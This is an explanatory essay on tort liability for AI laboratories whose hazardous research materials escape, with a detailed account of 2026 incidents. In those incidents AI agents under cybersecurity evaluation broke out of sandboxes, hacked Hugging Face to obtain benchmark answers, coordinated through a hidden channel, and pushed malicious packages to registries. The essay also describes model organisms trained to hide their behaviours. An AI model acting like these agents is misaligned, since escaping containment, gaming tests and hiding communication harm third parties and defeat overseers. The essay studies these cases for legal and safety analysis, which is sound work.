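# Liability for negligent containment of hazardous AI research materials

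## What can get out of an AI laboratory and what a damages claim requires

Liability for negligent containment is the obligation to pay for harm that follows when an organisation carelessly lets something dangerous escape. The organisations here are AI laboratories, meaning the companies, universities and contractors that develop, store or test AI models. Much of what they work with is never sold. A hazardous research artefact is anything, whether a file or a running program, that people make or keep for AI research and that could cause serious harm outside the laboratory. Containment is the set of measures that keep the artefact and its effects where they belong, such as access rules, separated networks, monitoring and limits on who may copy what.

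People harmed by a containment failure usually seek compensation through tort law, the mostly judge-made law that lets injured people sue whoever injured them. Tort law is important for AI because legislators have made few other rules. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls the advance regulation of developing and releasing the largest models "anemic" and expects AI to be regulated mainly through tort law until that changes. Tort rules vary between countries and between American states, and most of the writing on AI laboratories covers American law.

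### What laboratories hold

The most valuable item is usually a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Ramakrishnan relates that when OpenAI installed its o3 model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, its staff arrived with armed guards and carried the weights in locked metal briefcases. Researchers need the weights, not just a chat window, because working out how a model arrives at its outputs generally requires examining and changing those numbers. But Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, explains in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that anyone who holds the weights can bypass the developer's safeguards, whereas a company can police a model that runs on its own machines.

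Laboratories also run models with the safeguards already off, because a model's refusal to write an attack doesn't show what it could do for someone who had removed the refusal. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the main experiments in *ExploitGym* with safeguards disabled, under programmes that give trusted researchers special access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model they tried, produced working attacks on 157 of 898 tasks within a two-hour limit.

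ExploitGym is also a collection of attack material. Each task gives the model a real flaw in software such as the Linux kernel or Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with an input that triggers it. The model has to turn that input into an exploit, a program that gets the attacker's own code to run on the machine. Researchers want such collections because testing whether a flaw can be turned into an attack helps them measure how dangerous it is and how urgently defenders need to repair it. The flaws in ExploitGym are already known, so the more sensitive items may well be the exploits that models write during the test, some of which nobody had written before.

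Some models misbehave because researchers trained them to. Waiting for a dangerous trait to appear naturally is slow, and the trait may be hard to recognise when it does, so researchers build models that have it, called model organisms by analogy with laboratory mice. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes four kinds, each trained on a minimal dataset to produce one clear failure. One kind is trained only on examples in which a user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it, and the model counts as sycophantic if it then confirms wrong answers too. *AuditBench* (2026) supplies a suite of models with hidden behaviours so that researchers can compare methods of finding them. Those models have to resist disclosing their behaviours when asked directly, because otherwise they would be poor stand-ins for models that conceal theirs. A small model that agrees with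 wrong answers would do little harm outside the laboratory. A highly capable model with a hidden harmful behaviour could do more, since whoever came across it would have no reason to suspect anything.

Datasets of dangerous knowledge are easier to overlook because they can be harmful without a model. For example, a laboratory might keep a file of expert answers to questions about making a pathogen spread more easily, to check whether a model has that knowledge or whether an attempt to remove it worked. An outsider could learn the same information directly from the file.

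The last kind is more an activity than an object. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task by taking actions on computer systems, and an agent under test can do damage without anyone copying anything. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI runs such evaluations to learn what its models can do and which safeguards a release will need.

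### Four ways out

How the artefact got out affects the legal position, mainly because it settles whose act came last before the harm.

In a theft, an outsider or an insider takes a copy unlawfully. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-point scale from the research organisation RAND. That would mean they can withstand conventional attacks but remain open to espionage by technically advanced states. The rating comes from two unnamed people, so it is only an indication. If a criminal uses a stolen model to hurt somebody, the laboratory's natural defence is that the criminal did the damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says the modern trend is for courts to accept that defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable,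 which is hard for a company to claim after publishing warnings about exactly such misuse. It adds that some courts may refuse these suits anyway, as some have refused suits against gun manufacturers. The closest precedent favours the victims. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court recognised that a holder of anthrax has a duty to guard against a third party stealing it and killing with it. Nuclear operators likewise remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025).

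A leak involves no outside break-in. An engineer leaves weights on an unprotected server, or a testing partner entitled to hold a copy passes it to a colleague who is not. An employee who secretly copies the weights to sell them is a thief, though the security failure may look much the same. Whoever ends up using the copy acts last, and may be malicious, careless or unaware of what they have. The mistake may also be someone else's rather than the laboratory's. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking the tester properly, and a malicious insider there who misuses it. In his view, the developer can still be liable for entrusting the model so carelessly.

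Mistaken publication is the laboratory's own act. Someone uploads a private file to a public repository, or the laboratory deliberately releases weights after misjudging how dangerous they are. Here too, a user's act is normally the last one before the harm, but the user did not have to break through any security. Once weights are on the open internet, the developer can no longer monitor or repair the model. Unlike a leak, a deliberate release has the benefit of letting outside researchers study the model. A jury deciding whether the release was reasonable would need to weigh that benefit against the risk.

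In an escape, an agent under test acts on outside systems without permission, whether or not its weights leave the laboratory. The test can lead to harm without any decision by an outsider, so the last human act is often the laboratory's, either starting the test or letting it continue. The agent itself cannot be sued because it is not a legal person. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a company could plausibly be liable under existing law if its researchers prompted a model to write a computer worm that got through a weakness in the company's containment and spread to millions of machines. A 2025 California statute bars defendants from raising an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

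An escape can also lead to publication. During the Hugging Face incident, agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

### What the injured person has to prove

Suppose an escaped AI agent gets into a cold store's control system and shuts off the refrigeration, spoiling a stock of medicines. The owner sues the laboratory for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The owner has to establish a duty, a breach of it, causation and a loss for which the law allows damages. The owner must ordinarily show that their version of any disputed fact is more likely true than not.

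Duty means that the laboratory owed this owner reasonable care, even if the two had never dealt with each other. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that the duty does not come from a contract and that a company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. Ramakrishnan argues that a laboratory's duty extends to storing weights, moving them, lending them to testers and running models internally.

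Breach means that the laboratory fell short of the standard of care, the level of precaution that a court requires of a reasonable laboratory. In the cold-store case, the evidence would concern how the test network was separated from the internet, who was watching, and what they did when something looked wrong. Evidence that the laboratory followed industry practice would help its defence but would not be decisive. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without one.

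Causation can be hard to prove because the claimant must show that the laboratory's carelessness made the difference, not only that the laboratory was careless and its agent did the damage. If a laboratory had no one on watch at night, but its agent reached the cold store in four seconds, too fast for any human to stop it, the missing watch was a breach but did not cause the loss. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the opacity of AI models will defeat many claims at this point, since nobody can trace how one more round of testing would have changed what a model did. Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the requirement when it would shut out a whole class of deserving claimants, as they did for people with cancers from asbestos. He cites a 1998 ruling by the federal appeals judge Guido Calabresi, under which a jury may find that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent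 because it raised the chance of that kind of accident.

That reply seems right for the owner of the cold store, who knows what happened and whose agent did it. It applies much less well to someone harmed by the use of a stolen model. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses AI to obtain someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The victim is even less likely to learn which laboratory the model came from.

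Finally, the loss must be recoverable. Spoiled medicines count because they are damaged property. A clinic that cancels a week of appointments because the medicines never arrived loses income without any injury to its own people or property. This is pure economic loss, for which a duty of care exists only in narrow circumstances.

### Negligence and strict liability

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. The claimant still has to prove causation and a recoverable loss, but not breach of duty.

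If the laboratory ran its test carelessly and the owner of the cold store can prove it, the laboratory pays under both negligence and strict liability. The rules differ when the laboratory took every reasonable precaution and the agent got out through a flaw that nobody knew of. The owner then bears the loss under negligence, and the laboratory bears it under strict liability. The rules also differ, less obviously, when the laboratory was careless but the proof is in its own logs, which the owner cannot obtain or understand. In practice, this second difference may matter as much as the textbook one.

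American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. They consider the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but they describe courts as quite hesitant to add to the list. Product liability law, which is partly strict, is a poor fit for containment because it covers things that a business sells or distributes, not artefacts that a laboratory was storing or testing. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

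### Compensation, deterrence and other remedies

Damages are meant to compensate the person who suffered the loss and to deter negligence, because the prospect of paying them gives a laboratory a reason to take care. Most viable claims settle before judgment, so a laboratory's expectations about payment matter more than the occasional verdict.

Compensating victims and deterring carelessness are separate purposes, and one can be achieved without the other. Suppose the cold store loses $2 million in stock and the clinics it supplies lose $3 million in income that no court will award. The owner recovers in full, but the laboratory has paid only $2 million for an accident that cost other people $5 million. If it expects the same next time, it has too little reason to spend on containment. If a regulator also fines the laboratory $3 million, the laboratory bears the whole cost of the accident,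 but the clinics still receive nothing because the fine goes to the state. Insurance can have the opposite effect, paying every victim while the laboratory's premium barely changes.

A regulator can impose a fine for breaking a safety rule before anybody gets hurt, which is an advantage over damages. Punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish and deter, still depend on an injured person who sues. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could in principle halt a reckless test in advance. But somebody has to know about the test to ask for the order, and outsiders seldom know what a laboratory is running. An injunction after a leak comes late, because an order to delete a file binds the people it names, and others may have copies.

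Much therefore depends on damages. Whether they are adequate depends on whether a laboratory deciding how much to spend on containment expects to pay for what gets out, and on whether the people harmed get paid.

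## Who was harmed by the 2026 escapes of AI agents, and who has sued

In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers. So far the victims seem to have borne their own losses. No damages award or settlement has been publicly reported, and the best-known lawsuit comes from a group whose own computers are not known to have been attacked.

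### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious escape that OpenAI has acknowledged happened while it was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used the ExploitGym collection and switched off the classifiers that normally stop a model from doing dangerous cyber work. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure and ExploitGym's maintainers did not help operate it. OpenAI is therefore the obvious defendant for a victim to sue. The agents were supposed to stay off the internet, but they got out through a weakness in an internal service they were allowed to use. Hugging Face believes the agents attacked it to cheat on the test, having guessed that it might hold the answers.

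Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the fullest public chronology. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but it quotes at length from the complaint. The complaint relies heavily on two reports of 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI would find it awkward to dispute facts taken from its own report.

According to that account, agents had reached the internet by 26 May. OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to administrator access across several clusters of machines. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the complaint in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court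 to stop its AI agents hacking again*, about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents obtained confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. They also reached the production database that held the benchmark's solutions, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

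Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it the following week. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but didn't know which model the system used. Until OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the models were its own, Hugging Face, which had the strongest claim, had no known defendant to sue. Hugging Face also disclosed more detail than OpenAI, judging by the headline of Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI's technical report came out more than six weeks after the attack.

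Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done before it could be confident it had removed them. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attack because they could not tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers to review more than 17,000 recorded actions. The known losses, for which press accounts give no figure, are therefore mostly staff time, computing time and the exposure of confidential material.

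Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million in computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defences. That figure isn't an estimate of loss, because the computing power was intended for future defences and its value has no obvious connection to what the break-in cost. Delangue also asked OpenAI to publish the full record of the agents' actions. As of late July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. In early August, Delangue told CNN that the two companies were having good talks, according to the Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). No agreement has become public since.

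Delangue gave two reasons for not suing. He thought cooperation mattered more than confrontation in AI at the moment, and his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long litigation against the largest developers. Both reasons would apply to many likely victims. AI agents looking for code, data or test answers tend to go to the companies that keep them, and those companies often depend on good relations with the laboratories. Nvidia, which agreed to buy Hugging Face in September, can afford a lawsuit, but it sells chips to the AI industry and may be no keener to sue a large customer.

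The cause of the break-in is also disputed. Delangue calls it the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent and wants an industry-wide response. Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, reports that some security researchers instead blame human error, saying OpenAI may not have isolated a test environment properly. The Next Web suggests that if one engineer misconfigured a sandbox, OpenAI owes an apology rather than a fund. That may be right as industry politics, but such a mistake would tend to strengthen a negligence suit, because a claimant could show that it was a breach of duty. If no reasonable precaution would have stopped the escape, the victim would bear the loss.

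### The other escapes

OpenAI's agents may also have attacked RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download Ruby code. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, says the attack took place in May, involved hundreds of packages and forced the registry to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later connected it to OpenAI's agents because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating. If OpenAI doesn't accept the connection, a claimant would, unlike Hugging Face, have to prove from such clues that the agents were OpenAI's.

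OpenAI's agents also targeted an Australian government website containing health information. Bot Mutiny identifies an Australian Medicare portal that an agent entered in June, and reports that the government learned of the intrusion from an email. Dickinson Wright mentions reports of attempted hacks of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, as well as more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website. A scan looks for weaknesses and may do no damage, so the count is a better measure of the agents' activity than of anyone's losses. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties".

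Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's admission. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One model published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python package registry, and it ran on 15 systems. Google also disclosed unauthorised access during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

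No downstream party is publicly known to have claimed a loss from any of these escapes, so the third column below lists people who could plausibly have a loss. No payment to a victim is publicly known either.

| Escape | Direct victims | Possible downstream parties | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Users with private data there; developers who rely on ExploitGym scores | Investigation and repair; exposed data and credentials |
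| RubyGems, May | The registry | Programmers and companies that use its packages | Interrupted sign-ups; attempts to take access keys |
| Anthropic's evaluations, from April | Three organisations; owners of the 15 systems | Customers of those organisations | Unauthorised access; malicious code run |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | The government body running it | People whose information it holds | Unauthorised access |

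None of the reports mentions a physical injury or a wrecked machine. After a break-in, an organisation has to find out what happened, change its credentials and check whether the agent left anything behind, and most of the cost is wages. If an agent gets into forty organisations and each spends $20,000 on this work, the total is $800,000. But most organisations would not sue over $20,000, given what a lawsuit against a large AI company costs, so the laboratory may never pay any of it, even if it is obviously at fault.

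The 15 systems show that a test can harm people far removed from it. Their owners presumably had no dealings with Anthropic and weren't its intended target. They used a public registry, as programmers routinely do, after a model under evaluation had put something harmful in it. They still count as direct victims because the code ran on their systems. A customer who lost business because one of those systems went down would be a downstream party with a harder claim.

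### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued the company OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST has not, to its knowledge, been the victim of an autonomous hack. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he decided it was important that "somebody do it" after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't take legal action and Nvidia announced its purchase of Hugging Face.

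The suit depends on three California laws. One makes the break-in unlawful, another lets LASST sue over it, and the third bars OpenAI from blaming the agents in its defense.

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (Penal Code section 502), which prohibits knowingly accessing someone else's computer, or causing it to be accessed, without permission. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for harmful code. According to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the suit alleges that the agents stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and gained access to parts of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's service.

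Section 502 is a criminal provision, but it also lets the owner or lessee of the computer or data sue for compensation. This includes reasonable spending to check whether an intruder altered anything, and such checks were much of what Hugging Face had to do. Hugging Face would normally have three years to sue, so its decision in the summer of 2026 need not be final. LASST owned none of the computers or data, so it has no such claim.

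LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private party challenge a business practice that breaks another law if the party lost money or property because of the practice. LASST argues that it has standing, meaning the right to bring the case, because its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to explain the break-in to officials, other organisations and the public, and have held three briefings.

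The theory has support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), in which the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue under this law if it diverted staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. OpenAI could argue that LASST exists to deal with dangerous technology, so briefing people about an AI incident was its ordinary work, not a diversion of staff time. The size of the loss probably matters less than whether there was one. If the theory succeeds, groups like LASST could bring cases that the direct victims would rather avoid, but they couldn't recover the victims' money.

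LASST also argues that OpenAI's conduct was unfair as well as unlawful. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes its objection to OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". The objection is that OpenAI benefits from the tests while other people bear the harm when they go wrong. LASST points to a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. Organisations that follow this advice pay for protection against threats that include OpenAI's own agents.

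#### What AB 316 changes

The third law is Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code and in force since 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the claimant's alleged harm. LASST says that OpenAI developed and deployed the agents and is responsible for what they did.

The statute removes only one defence. OpenAI can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and it can argue that someone else was partly at fault. If Hugging Face sued for negligence and had carelessly exposed the leaked credentials, OpenAI could ask the court to reduce the damages accordingly. It is unclear from the public accounts who leaked them.

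Even without AB 316, courts may well have rejected the autonomy argument. Dickinson Wright cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal refused to treat an airline's chatbot as a separate entity responsible for its own bad answer. It also cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. AB 316 settles the question in California and saves claimants the cost of arguing it.

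However, it doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, as section 502 requires. Proving knowledge looks like the hardest part of the case once LASST gets past standing. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding knowledge of something they had good reason to suspect. It relies on OpenAI's decisions to disable the cyber guardrails and to give agents tasks that they couldn't solve as intended, and also alleges poor supervision. Atkins (2026) describes the central accusation as a failure to rein in hundreds of agents that OpenAI knew were running amok.

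The restart on 7 July may be the best evidence for this. By then OpenAI had taken a compromised system offline, so somebody there knew that something had gone wrong. But knowing that agents had misbehaved inside a test network doesn't mean knowing that they would enter Hugging Face's servers four days later. A court could find that the restart was careless without finding that OpenAI knew what would follow.

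LASST also quotes reasoning, found by METR, in which some of the agents called their own conduct "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written that, a court might attribute the employee's knowledge to the company, but it's much less clear that a court can do the same with a program's output. Treating software as a mere instrument prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it also makes it harder for LASST to attribute what they "knew" to OpenAI. The reasoning would still be useful if LASST could show that a human at OpenAI had read it in time to act.

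#### An injunction and no damages

LASST asks for no damages, which it couldn't get under the Unfair Competition Law. That law lets a private claimant obtain an injunction or restitution, which is the return of money or property the defendant took. LASST asks for an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It also asks for an order against unlawful or unfair business practices and for its legal fees.

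Whitmer hopes an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. The order would add the risk of punishment for contempt to the existing prohibition. But its main clause, like section 502, forbids only knowing access. If OpenAI didn't know in July that its agents were entering Hugging Face, the same events might not have breached the order. The clause about unfair practices could cover careless testing more easily, though a judge may find it too vague to enforce without specific requirements for isolation or monitoring.

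OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit", but it describes the incident as serious and says it has taken a series of actions in response. According to Dickinson Wright, it also points to its technical report, its slowing of development and a model it held back for not meeting its safety standards. Good conduct after the incident may persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary, since injunctions concern future conduct, but it would not defeat a claim for losses already suffered. LASST lists the other escapes to argue that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again unless the court intervenes.

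The case was still at an early stage in autumn 2026. Dickinson Wright reported on 9 November that OpenAI was fighting it, and mentioned no ruling.

### Why the federal hacking law fits badly

The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a criminal law that also allows civil claims, usually by a victim with at least $5,000 in losses. The cost of responding to a break-in counts toward that amount, so Hugging Face would probably reach it easily, though some of the smaller victims might not.

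The larger obstacle is intent, because the relevant provisions generally require someone to access a computer intentionally without authorisation, or to transmit something that they intend to cause damage. OpenAI's staff intended to run an evaluation. The agents' great persistence in the break-in doesn't obviously help a claimant who can't show that someone at the company meant them to enter outside systems. In remarks to Bloomberg relayed in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

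A claimant who alleges carelessness instead of intent faces another barrier, because the Act excludes civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". This exclusion keeps an anti-hacking law from becoming a general remedy for faulty products. A laboratory could argue that a poorly trained model or a leaky sandbox is badly designed software. The claimant might reply that the fault lay in how the laboratory ran and supervised the test, not in the software's design. Even if a court accepted this, the claimant would still have to show the intentional access that the Act requires.

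The exclusion applies only to claims under the Act, so it does not prevent an ordinary negligence suit under state law. California's section 502 is somewhat more promising than the federal Act because it expressly covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed, and because it requires knowledge, which may be easier to prove than intention. But neither statute is a good way to recover damages from a laboratory that was only careless.

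Stanciuc notes that it is also uncertain whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should bear the blame. This matters a great deal for agents sold to customers. Dickinson Wright notes that one large provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. In the Hugging Face case, the same company built the model and ran the test, so the question does not arise. It would arise if a laboratory had hired a contractor to run the evaluation.

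### State attorneys general and the White House

A state attorney general can sue without having been hacked or having spent staff time on somebody else's hack. In its complaint against OpenAI, for example, the Florida Attorney General's Office relies on its authority to act in the public interest by enforcing the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices and bringing common-law claims.

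Florida filed that complaint on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, and it mainly concerns the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the legal grounds. The state wants damages, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. It is also suing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally.

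Florida later added the escapes to its case. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Florida alleges that AI developers are investigating tens of thousands of instances in which their products bypassed guardrails, escaped sandboxes or did something similar. The figure covers incidents under investigation across the industry, not proven break-ins. The injunction would go much further than the order LASST wants, since it could stop development before anybody else gets hurt.

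Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to headlines from Reuters and The Verge collected in PULSE's *Attacked by A.I. Agents, This Start-Up Embarked on a Crusade* (2026). A subpoena can compel a company to hand over internal records before anyone has sued. If those records become public, they could help a private claimant prove what OpenAI's staff knew and when.

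The White House has made private liability more important by preferring it to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Several members of Congress evidently doubt that existing law achieves this and have proposed bills to extend developers' liability.

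The 2026 escapes give some support to those doubts. The threat of a suit alone can influence a laboratory, but the strongest potential claimant announced within weeks that it would not sue, and the most relevant federal statute requires intent, which careless laboratories generally lack. Negligence law may fill part of the gap, but no court has yet decided how it applies to an escaped agent, so neither the laboratories nor their victims can reliably predict what a claim is worth.

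On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force issued something closer to a rule. It told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and to repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification. This followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. Prompt reports would make private claims more practical, though a laboratory that expects a lawsuit has an obvious reason to delay. Hugging Face, for example, learned whose agents had attacked it only when OpenAI told the public, and an organisation that never detects an intrusion depends entirely on the laboratory to reveal it.

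## How the prospect of paying damages is meant to make a laboratory careful

A laboratory that tests how well an AI agent can attack software keeps the results, but other people may suffer much of the damage if the agent escapes. Economists call this kind of cost a negative externality. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) recommends the textbook remedy of making whoever creates the cost pay for it.

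A laboratory would take some care even if nobody could sue. Its model weights are valuable, so it has its own reasons to guard them against thieves. It has much less to lose from the leak of a file about pathogens that it never meant to sell, or from an agent that damages somebody else's servers. Customers can punish a careless company by going elsewhere, but as Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability*, people with no market relationship to the company cannot.

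In the economic argument, a laboratory compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $1 million. A laboratory that nobody can sue counts only its own losses, but the prospect of paying damages makes it count other people's too. It should then take every precaution that prevents more expected loss than it costs and leave out the rest, because the aim is to minimize the total cost of accidents and precautions rather than the risk alone.

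### The Hand test and efficient care

Judges make a similar comparison when they decide whether somebody was negligent. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, a tanker's propeller made a hole in it, and it sank. The man employed to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because the man was absent. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away, the gravity of the resulting injury and the burden of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability multiplied by the injury. Hand put no figures on these, but he held that somebody should have been aboard during working hours in such a busy harbour.

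Hand's formula uses the whole probability of an accident, which is correct if the precaution would remove the risk entirely. Most precautions only reduce the risk, so the more general form of the test requires a precaution when it costs less than the reduction in the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss.

Suppose a laboratory's agent evaluations carry a 2% chance each year of an escape that causes $1 billion in losses. For $8 million a year, the laboratory could run them on a physically separate network with staff watching at all hours, which would cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected loss would fall from $20 million a year to $5 million. Because the measure costs less than the $15 million in expected losses it prevents, a laboratory that leaves it out is negligent under the Hand test.

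If spending a further $6 million a year on precautions would cut the annual chance of a billion-dollar accident from 0.5% to 0.1%, it would reduce expected damages by only $4 million a year. A reasonable laboratory could therefore decline to spend the money, leaving the annual chance of an accident at 0.5%.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) defines the efficient level of care as the one that minimizes the total cost to society, *x* + *p(x)h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the loss if one happens. If a laboratory can vary its spending continuously, it should stop at the point where one more dollar spent on care would reduce the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

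### Why the two rules differ on how much testing to do

Under ideal conditions, negligence and strict liability both lead the laboratory to take the $8 million measure. Under strict liability it pays for every accident, so a year of testing costs it $13 million with the measure ($8 million plus $5 million in expected damages) and $20 million without. Under negligence it pays damages only if it was careless, so the year costs it $8 million with the measure and $20 million without. Shavell credits the economist John Prather Brown with first proving, in 1973, that both rules produce efficient care.

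Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, added the activity level, which is how much of a risky activity someone does, as distinct from how carefully they do it. In his example, a motorist who drives carefully owes nothing under negligence to the pedestrians he still occasionally hits, so he has no reason to count that risk when he decides whether to drive. Under strict liability he pays for those accidents, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the remaining risk.

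Suppose a year of testing is worth $10 million to a laboratory and nothing to anyone else. Under negligence, the laboratory takes the required precaution, pays $8 million and gains $2 million. But the testing costs society $13 million, including the remaining risk, so society is $3 million worse off. Under strict liability, the laboratory would bear the full $13 million and cancel the tests. In practice, a laboratory usually chooses how much to test rather than whether to test at all. It can run fewer evaluations, use fewer agents at once or keep the most capable models out of the riskiest tests.

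Courts could in principle treat excessive activity as negligence, but Shavell doubts they are competent to decide how many miles a person should drive. Courts would have at least as much trouble deciding how many evaluations a laboratory should run. Weil observes that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worthwhile or a lighter car would have sufficed. He expects that in AI cases, a court would similarly examine whether the company used well-established safety practices, but probably not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all.

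The boundary between care and activity can move, however. Shavell expects courts to include an activity in the standard of care when they can easily tell how much of it is appropriate. A judge could find OpenAI's quick restart of its evaluations in July 2026 careless without a theory of how much testing is ideal.

A negligence rule can also give a laboratory too little reason to research better containment. Once the laboratory has taken the required measure, it owes nothing for the remaining 0.5% risk, so reducing that risk would not lower its liability. If it did invent a better measure, courts could even require it to use that measure in future. Under strict liability, every tenth of a percentage point it removes from the risk saves it $1 million a year. Weil considers this a major advantage of strict liability, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe.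 He also recognises that safety research is a public good. Other laboratories can use a published discovery without paying for it, so even strict liability may produce too little research.

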